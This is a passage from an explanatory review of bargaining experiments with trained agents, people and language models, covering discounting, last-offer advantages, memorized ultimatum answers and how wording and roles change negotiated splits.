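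Prosocial pairs, the agents with the most cooperative goal, needed 3.7 turns when they could only send messages and 2.3 when they could not communicate at all. Messages gave them a way to learn each other's values, and they used the extra turns to find a better deal. If each extra turn had reduced the deal's value by 18 percent, an earlier but worse deal could have been better for both.

A pair can split the items unequally and still get a high total. Prosocial pairs got 95 percent of the best possible total even without communicating. Cao and colleagues had expected that a pair that couldn't communicate might do surprisingly well by letting one agent take everything it valued.

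### Trained agents and people

Li, Lanctot and colleagues tested their agents with people, who played for real money in a game where the items kept their value over time. A game ended without a deal after ten moves or 120 seconds. Each move was an offer or an acceptance, so an offer on the tenth move could not be accepted. The time limit still put some pressure on players.

When people played each other, 482 of 483 games ended in a deal, and each player earned 6.93 points on average. In theory this game should have been close to an ultimatum, but people failed to agree much less often than in some of the earlier experiments with money. Here both players could often gain by giving up things they didn't want, and neither could see how much the other was getting.

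People also played against five agents, chosen from more than 100 that had learned without any human data. They reached a deal in 526 of 547 games (96 percent).

| Agent | People's average points | Agent's average points | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only against itself | 5.86 | 6.50 | 38.1 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 28.1 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 33.1 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 41.4 |
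| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 44.2 |

The researchers picked these agents by how they had played against other agents. The competitive agents had earned the most points in those games, but against people they earned less than the cooperative agent did. The agent trained only against itself earned the most against people, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure that it beat the cooperative and fair agents.

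When agents played each other, the fair agent produced the most equal results. When it played people, it earned 1.4 points less than they did, so a buyer of negotiating software might prefer another agent. But it was the only agent whose games with people came close to the combined total of two human players (13.4 points compared with 13.9).

The goals given to the agents also predicted their behavior poorly. When looking ahead, one of the two competitive agents had used a measure that penalizes unequal payoffs. Researchers therefore have to test how an agent bargains even when they know its goal.

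### Cooperation or surrender

Soft's regret fell by 40 percent between Li and Wellman's two settings, which may mean that discounting and random endings reward cooperation. The estimate used for Tough's payoff also gives the payoffs of Soft and FCP, and how far they fell short of the equilibrium mix.

| Strategy | Own points, ten-round setting | Opponent's points, ten-round setting | Own points, thirty-round setting | Opponent's points, thirty-round setting |
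|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| FCP | 5.5 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Tough | 4.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Soft still did badly in the thirty-round setting. It earned 3 points less than its opponents, and every trained method had a lower regret. Its improvement probably came from changes in its opponents' behavior. When refusals greatly reduce expected payoffs, agents have a reason to open with smaller demands, because an extreme one risks losing a good deal. Soft accepts every offer, so it benefits when its opponents have learned from other agents' refusals to ask for less. Opponents also stood to lose more by refusing, so they may have accepted more of Soft's random opening offers instead of making a counteroffer.

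Soft also never proposes a trade that would help both sides, and it would accept all the hats even if it valued only books. This is closer to surrender than to cooperation, and it leaves Soft open to exploitation. Li and Wellman found that the best reply to Soft is Tough.

FCP is better evidence that the thirty-round setting rewards agreement on reasonable terms. It earned nearly as much as the strongest agents, and its opponents earned slightly more than it did, even though its training rewarded only its own points. Its results show that a selfish agent can do well by being easy to deal with, as the theory of costly delay predicts.

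The clearest result is for Tough, an agent that never accepts an offer. It loses much more when delay reduces expected payoffs, so a test with these rules is good for exposing stubbornness but less good for distinguishing a considerate agent from one that gives in.

Two additions would help with that. One is a fixed strategy that accepts any offer worth at least half of the pool to itself, and otherwise proposes trades that seem to benefit both sides. If it did much better than Soft, the rules would be rewarding more than quick acceptance. The other is a prosocial agent like those that Cao and colleagues trained, tested against selfish opponents as well as other prosocial agents. It would lose points by giving things up, and a tester could measure how many.

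## Tests of language models

A language model is trained on huge amounts of text and then taught to follow instructions. Unlike an agent trained to bargain, it usually has not practiced the game. The tester gives the model written rules and a goal, then asks for an offer or an answer. How it plays depends on how it interprets the instructions, whether it can work out the game, and what its training text contained about bargaining. That text probably included many explanations of the ultimatum game.

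Developers have also replaced the models that researchers tested in 2024, so those results are mainly of historical interest. But the tests exposed problems that testers of newer models still face.

### Recognizing the last offer

In early 2024, Bianchi and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 recognized the last offer in the two games described earlier, the ordinary ultimatum game and the version with a third turn. The pie was 10 units. GPT-4 answered the last offer in both games, as player 2 in the first and player 1 in the second. A selfish player in that position should accept any positive amount.

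The researchers set the offers themselves, from 0 to 10 units, and collected 20 answers to each. In the ordinary game, GPT-4 accepted nearly every positive offer. In the three-turn game, it often refused small offers, and its acceptance rate rose with the size of the offer.

GPT-4 sometimes named the ultimatum game in its written reasoning. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that it had memorized the textbook rule of accepting anything above zero but didn't apply the rule once the game looked different. GPT-4 may also have lost track of the turns. The researchers report that all the models they tested had trouble understanding when a game was over, and a player who expects another chance has reason to refuse a low offer. The experiment tested only how GPT-4 responded to offers, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have used the last offer to claim 9 units for itself.

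In a longer version, two models bargained freely over $100 for up to eight turns. Player 1 almost always got the larger share, except when GPT-3.5 had that role. If each turn is a single message, player 1 made the last offer that the other side could accept, on turn 7, which might explain the advantage. But player 1 also spoke first and held the money at the start, and either could explain it instead. A seven-turn game would give the last such offer to player 2, while player 1 would still speak first and start with the money.

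*GLEE* has many more games, about 33,700 between 13 models from 2024 and early 2025. In half of its bargaining settings, the players knew that the game had at most 12 rounds, so the second player would make the last offer. In the other half, they did not know the limit. Knowing the limit lowered the players' total earnings after discounting by 3 to 4 percentage points and changed the fairness score by less than 1 point.

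This could mean that the models ignored the last mover's advantage, but the fairness score falls slowly as splits become less even. An even split scores 1, a 60–40 split scores 0.96, and an 80–20 split scores 0.64. A game that ends without a deal also scores 1, because both players get the same amount. A deadline that caused more failures could therefore raise the score and hide some lopsided deals. Most games also ended long before the deadline. The models made about 92,800 decisions, and if every offer and every answer counts as one decision, the average game lasted 1.4 rounds.

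### Responding to discounting

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) described impatience to the models in words rather than as a number. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, one as seller and one as buyer, took turns naming prices for an item. The researchers told some pairs to be patient and others that they were busy and wanted to close the deal quickly, even at a slightly worse price.

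In the main comparison, both sides knew the seller's cost and the buyer's value, and the seller made the first offer. When the value was at least twice the cost, the seller got 78 percent of the gain if both sides were in a hurry and 63 percent if both were patient. Deng and colleagues used Rubinstein's formula for equally patient players to infer discount factors of 0.28 and 0.59 from these shares.

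The change went in the direction the theory predicts. The inferred discount factors are less convincing, because any seller's share between a half and the whole corresponds to some discount factor. A seller who opens high and a buyer who soon gives in would produce the same figures even if neither considered delay. Deng and colleagues point out that the seller's share stayed roughly constant as the item's value to the buyer rose, as the formula requires, but a fixed habit of conceding would also keep the share constant. When they kept the hurried instructions but told only the buyer about the other side, the two sides split the gain evenly. What the players knew about each other therefore affected the price more than the instructions about patience did.

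*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports 2026 experiments in which a seller can make a product for 30 a unit and a buyer can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be about 40 units or about 80. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and each knows both discount factors. In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained against a copy of itself. The researchers calculated that selfish players in equilibrium would agree after 1.25 rounds on average.

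| Buyer's and seller's discount factors | Average rounds | Share of possible value left after delay |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 4.02 | not applicable |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 3.39 | 75% |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 3.09 | 64% |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 2.82 | 65% |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 2.63 | 61% |

The models settled sooner when delay reduced their payoffs more, but always later than in equilibrium. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4, deals took more than twice as long as in equilibrium, even though a buyer who agrees in round 3 keeps only 16 percent of the profit from the deal.

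The researchers ran 540 negotiations with the discount factors removed from the instructions and the payoffs, and compared them with 540 in which both factors were 0.9. Bargaining took longer without the discount factors, but the deals created about as much value before discounting. The weaker models still accepted more deals that lost them money, and buyers still did best with Alibaba's models and worst with OpenAI's.

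The instructions lost both a formula and a penalty, so the extra rounds could come from either change. A third version that kept the formula but set both discount factors to 1 would separate the two effects. The researchers treat the formula mainly as a cue about pace.

Discounting also affected the division, but less than the theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13 percent of the value, but the models' buyers got 40 percent. When the buyer was much more patient, the equilibrium share was 91 percent, but the models' buyers got 71 percent. Like the people in the laboratory experiments, the models stayed closer to an even split than the theory predicts. According to the paper, patience accounts for 90 percent of the explained variation in the buyer's share. But the four factors the researchers analyzed explained only 15 percent of the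 total variation, so patience explained about 14 percent of the total.

Someone who sends a model to bargain can give it any discount factor, true or not. In theory, a player known to be patient gets a better deal. The researchers tested this for a buyer whose true factor was 0.9 by telling the model it was 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. Five of the nine models earned more for the buyer when told a factor below the true one. A model told it is impatient may settle sooner, and the buyer can gain more from the shorter delay than from a stronger bargaining position.

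### Playing the equilibrium against a mixed crowd

Srivastava and Aqlan entered a rule-based program in the *GLEE* competition, where it played against people, agents built on language models and the organizers' own programs. Its records show how this mixed group responds to discounting, but they don't separate language models from the other opponents.

The researchers used each opponent's answers to estimate the lowest share it would accept. In games with a known horizon where the program's discount factor was 0.95, the typical lowest share for opponents that the platform identified as AI agents was 51 percent of the pie when their own discount factor was 1, and 28 percent when it was 0.8. Rubinstein's formula for a game with unlimited rounds gives 100 and 17 percent. The opponents adjusted in the direction the formula predicts, but by much less.

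If the horizon is unknown, the program multiplies both players' discount factors by a "survival factor" of 0.97, as if each refusal carried a 3 percent risk of ending the game. With that risk, a game in which nobody ever agreed would last about 33 rounds on average. The hidden limit was round 99, so the factor is a precaution and doesn't describe the real rules.

The survival factor also prevents absurd answers. If the opponent's discount factor is 1 and the program's is 0.95, the unlimited-game formula gives the program a share of zero, because the opponent loses nothing by waiting. With the survival factor, the program's share is 28 percent. If both discount factors are 1, the unlimited-game formula is undefined, but adding the survival factor gives the program 51 percent.

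Srivastava and Aqlan chose a factor of 0.97 by judgment, then tried other values by replaying 3,000 games against recorded opponents. Values of 0.93 and 0.95 did about as well. Without the factor, the program earned 19 fewer rating points per game, with a margin of error of 8. That loss is small compared with the 274 to 330 points the program gained by adjusting its demands to what past players had earned.

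Pure equilibrium play scored 418 to 678 fewer points than the final program in replays where the records determined every answer from the opponent. Proposing and demanding even splits scored 443 to 603 fewer. To do well against these opponents, a player had to understand the theory and also know that many of them didn't follow it.

Many of those opponents seemed to treat half as special. In one comparison, where neither side knew the other's discount factor or the horizon, opponents accepted 83 percent of opening offers of exactly half, but 61 percent of offers of 48 percent of the pie. A player weighing only money against delay would have little reason to care so much about the 2 percent difference.

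### Whether quick deals are good deals

A model may settle early to avoid losses from delay, or because it doesn't notice that the terms are bad. In the buyer and seller game, a contract for the wrong quantity wastes possible profit, and a contract at the wrong price can leave one side worse off than no deal. The table shows six of the nine models from *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, each bargaining with a copy of itself.

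| Model | Average rounds | Share of possible value created, before discounting | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.45 | 98.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.48 | 89.8% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 98.2% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 3.31 | 99.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.40 | 84.6% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.75 | 98.7% | 0% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-14B were equally fast, but one in five of Qwen2.5-14B's deals lost money for one side. The instructions told both players to refuse such deals, and refusing would have left each with zero. GPT-4o-mini was slow and made even more losing deals. Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a model bargains.

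Among models that made sound deals, the speed of agreement strongly affected how much value they kept. After discounting, Gemini-2.5-Flash kept 79 percent of the possible value and GPT-5.2 kept 77 percent. Qwen3-Max kept only 51 percent, although its contracts were just as good. When the researchers let GPT-5.2 reason more before each move, it settled sooner and lost less to delay, but the contracts and how the value was divided did not change. At least some of the delay therefore came from too little reasoning rather than tactics.

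A bargainer can also get more by delaying. The researchers compared GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini as sellers, with each facing the other as the buyer. On average, GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 rounds longer and earned a profit of $931, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* describes the same combination on a larger scale, with more than 30 models and 5,000 games. More capable models created more joint value and took more from weaker opponents. So a deal between two unequal models can be efficient but bad for the side with the weaker one, which a score that adds up both players' payoffs would not show.

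### Why a short game stays close to an ultimatum

In a test game of three to five rounds with discount factors between 0.9 and 0.98, discounting or an outside option for each player does little to stop the game from turning into an ultimatum. As the earlier calculations showed, the last proposer still gets most of the pie over so few rounds.

Outside options change the players' shares more than the reasoning behind them. Suppose the pie is 100 and each player can leave with 30, an amount that shrinks with the pie. The last proposer must leave the other player 30, so the most anyone can get is 70. The table gives the last proposer's equilibrium share when both players know all of this.

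| Rounds | δ = 0.9, no outside options | δ = 0.9, 30 each | δ = 0.98, no outside options | δ = 0.98, 30 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 | 67 | 98 | 69 |
| 4 | 82 | 60 | 96 | 68 |
| 5 | 84 | 64 | 96 | 68 |

With a discount factor of 0.98, the last proposer gets 68 or 69 of the possible 70. The outside option guarantees the other player at least 30, but the last proposer can still make an ultimatum over the rest. The most even split in the table gives the last proposer 60 and the other player 40, and it occurs with a discount factor of 0.9, four rounds and outside options.

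Early rounds also matter more when the players don't know each other's values, as in Deal or No Deal, but not because of discounting. A designer who wants delay itself to restrain the players needs a longer game, stronger discounting, or a real chance that each refusal ends the game.

If a model can leave with 30 but accepts 20, the mistake is easy to detect. Neither fairness nor patience can explain that choice, since the model would also have avoided the smaller share by leaving. The loss-making deals in the buyer and seller game are the same mistake with an outside option of zero.

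### People bargaining with GPT-5.4

Fu and colleagues brought 78 people to a laboratory in Osaka in March 2026. Each played ten games over 100 points, with up to three rounds and discount factors of 0.6 for the first proposer and 0.4 for the other player. One group of 26 bargained with each other, and two groups bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, knowing which model they faced. In one of these two groups the model's points had no value to anyone, while in the other they could be paid out to a participant.

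| Bargainers | Games | Average opening offer by people | Offers below half that people accepted | Games without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 130 | 41.7 | 85% | 8.5% |
| Person and GPT-5.4 | 260 | 38.2 | 86% | 1.9% |
| Person and GPT-5.4, whose points could pay a person | 260 | 38.3 | 98% | 0% |

People offered the model 3.5 points less than they offered each other, and they proposed an even split to it 9 times out of 130, compared with 27 times to people. Still, their offers to the model, about 38 points, were much closer to the 42 or so they offered people than to the equilibrium offer of 16. Johnson and colleagues had found the same pattern with computer players. Most of the apparent generosity in these opening offers therefore doesn't depend on having a human opponent.

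People refused unfair offers from the model and from other people about equally often. When a person could be paid for the model's points, they accepted nearly all of its unfair offers. Fu and colleagues conclude that responders were reluctant to hurt the person who might be paid. But the instructions told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings. Some may have thought they would profit from the points of the model they were playing against, which would be a selfish reason to accept.

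As a proposer, GPT-5.4 offered 40 in 128 of its 130 openings in the group where its points were worthless, and in 125 of 130 in the other group. Several rules lead to 40 in this game. The round 2 pie is worth 40 to the responder, so a model that looked only one step ahead would offer that much. Dividing the pie in proportion to the two discount factors also gives a 60–40 split, and 40 is a typical human offer in ultimatum experiments.

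In the seven other openings, the model may sometimes have tried backward induction. One opening was 16, the correct answer. Another was 36, which would be correct if the two discount factors were swapped, and the other five were 64, which is what the proposer would keep in that case. This may be a coincidence, but these numbers are hard to explain as attempts at fairness.

The model's counteroffers look better informed. After refusing a person's opening offer, GPT-5.4 offered the person 58 or 59 points on average, close to the 60 that the earlier solution of this game gives as the correct offer in round 2. People in the same position offered the model only 19 points and each other 27. The model may have calculated its counteroffer, which would mean it recognized who held the ultimatum, but the proportional rule would produce nearly the same number.

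The model's refusals do not fit selfish play. Keeping about 42 points in round 2 was worth about 17 to the model, and in 40 of its 41 refusals it turned down more than its own counteroffer could bring it. Ochs and Roth found the same kind of disadvantageous counteroffers in people. The model had no money at stake, so it may have copied a human habit or not compared the two amounts before it refused.

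The model's generous counteroffers probably prevented many failures. Two people who disagreed in round 1 ended with nothing in 11 of 15 cases, compared with 5 of 38 when a person and the model disagreed in the group where the model's points were worthless.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) had 216 people and several language models play the same games, with people playing people and models playing models. People and models earned similar totals, but the models made more conservative proposals. In the earlier *GLEE* games, people who made the first offer did better than any of the 13 models in that role, and people who moved second did worse than all of them. When a person answered a model, the model's first offer strongly predicted its final payoff, with a correlation of 0.63. When a model answered a person, the correlation was 0.18. The opening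 offer seems to have influenced people more than it influenced models.

### Memorized games

A language model may know the answer to a test without being able to work it out. This is a particular risk with the one-round ultimatum game because it appears in so many textbooks. GPT-4's behavior in 2024 suggests that adding a single turn can be enough to show that a model can't work out the answer.

Fu and colleagues used a harder game, but they took its rules and both discount factors from the 1989 experiment by Ochs and Roth. GPT-5.4's training text may therefore have contained the equilibrium, the human results, or both. A model that offers 40 in this game could be recalling what people do.

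Changing the discount factors would help tell the explanations apart. If both were 0.7, the equilibrium offer would be 21. A model that looked only one step ahead would offer 70, one that divided the pie in proportion to the factors would offer 50, and one that repeated the usual human offer would stay near 40. Testers could also add or remove a round, which should change the equilibrium offer but not the other three.

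Even a correct answer to a new version wouldn't show what the model would do in ordinary use. A model may recognize an economics exercise and give the selfish solution as the expected answer, but bargain differently over the price of a used bicycle. Testers can check for this by putting the same payoffs into a different story, without the usual names for the players and the game.

### Wording, numbers and roles

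Small changes that theory treats as irrelevant can change how a model bargains. *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024), a study of several classic games, reports that the particular numbers in the payoffs can strongly affect how well a model plays. Bianchi and colleagues found that in their bargaining game with GPT-4, the first player's share grew with the sum, to almost 79 percent at $10 billion. People also refuse fewer unequal offers when the stakes are very high, so the model may have imitated them, even though its dollars were imaginary.

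Instructions about character had even larger effects. When Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-4 to be cunning and insult its opponent, it got the larger share as player 2 in 82 percent of the games that had a winner. Without the instruction, it almost never did. But its average payoff stayed at about 49, because more games ended with both players getting nothing.

Testers can also change a model's behavior unintentionally. Deng and colleagues found in early trials that Gemini treated its minimum acceptable price as a target and compromised on it, so they repeated in the instructions that the minimum was absolute. In the buyer and seller game, allowing only numerical offers, without free-form messages, raised the buyer's share from 42 to 51 percent when GPT-5-mini played both sides but had no detectable effect on GPT-5.2. Fu and colleagues cite experiments by Sinha and colleagues (2026) in which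 the average first offer and the division of the gains both changed with the language of the instructions.

A model's role can matter as much as its wording. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 91 percent of the value, which could reflect a ruthless buyer or a soft seller. As a seller against GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent, the lowest share of the three models, so its softness as a seller explains much of the lopsided split. A tester might have called the model generous after seeing it only as a seller, or greedy after seeing it only as a buyer.
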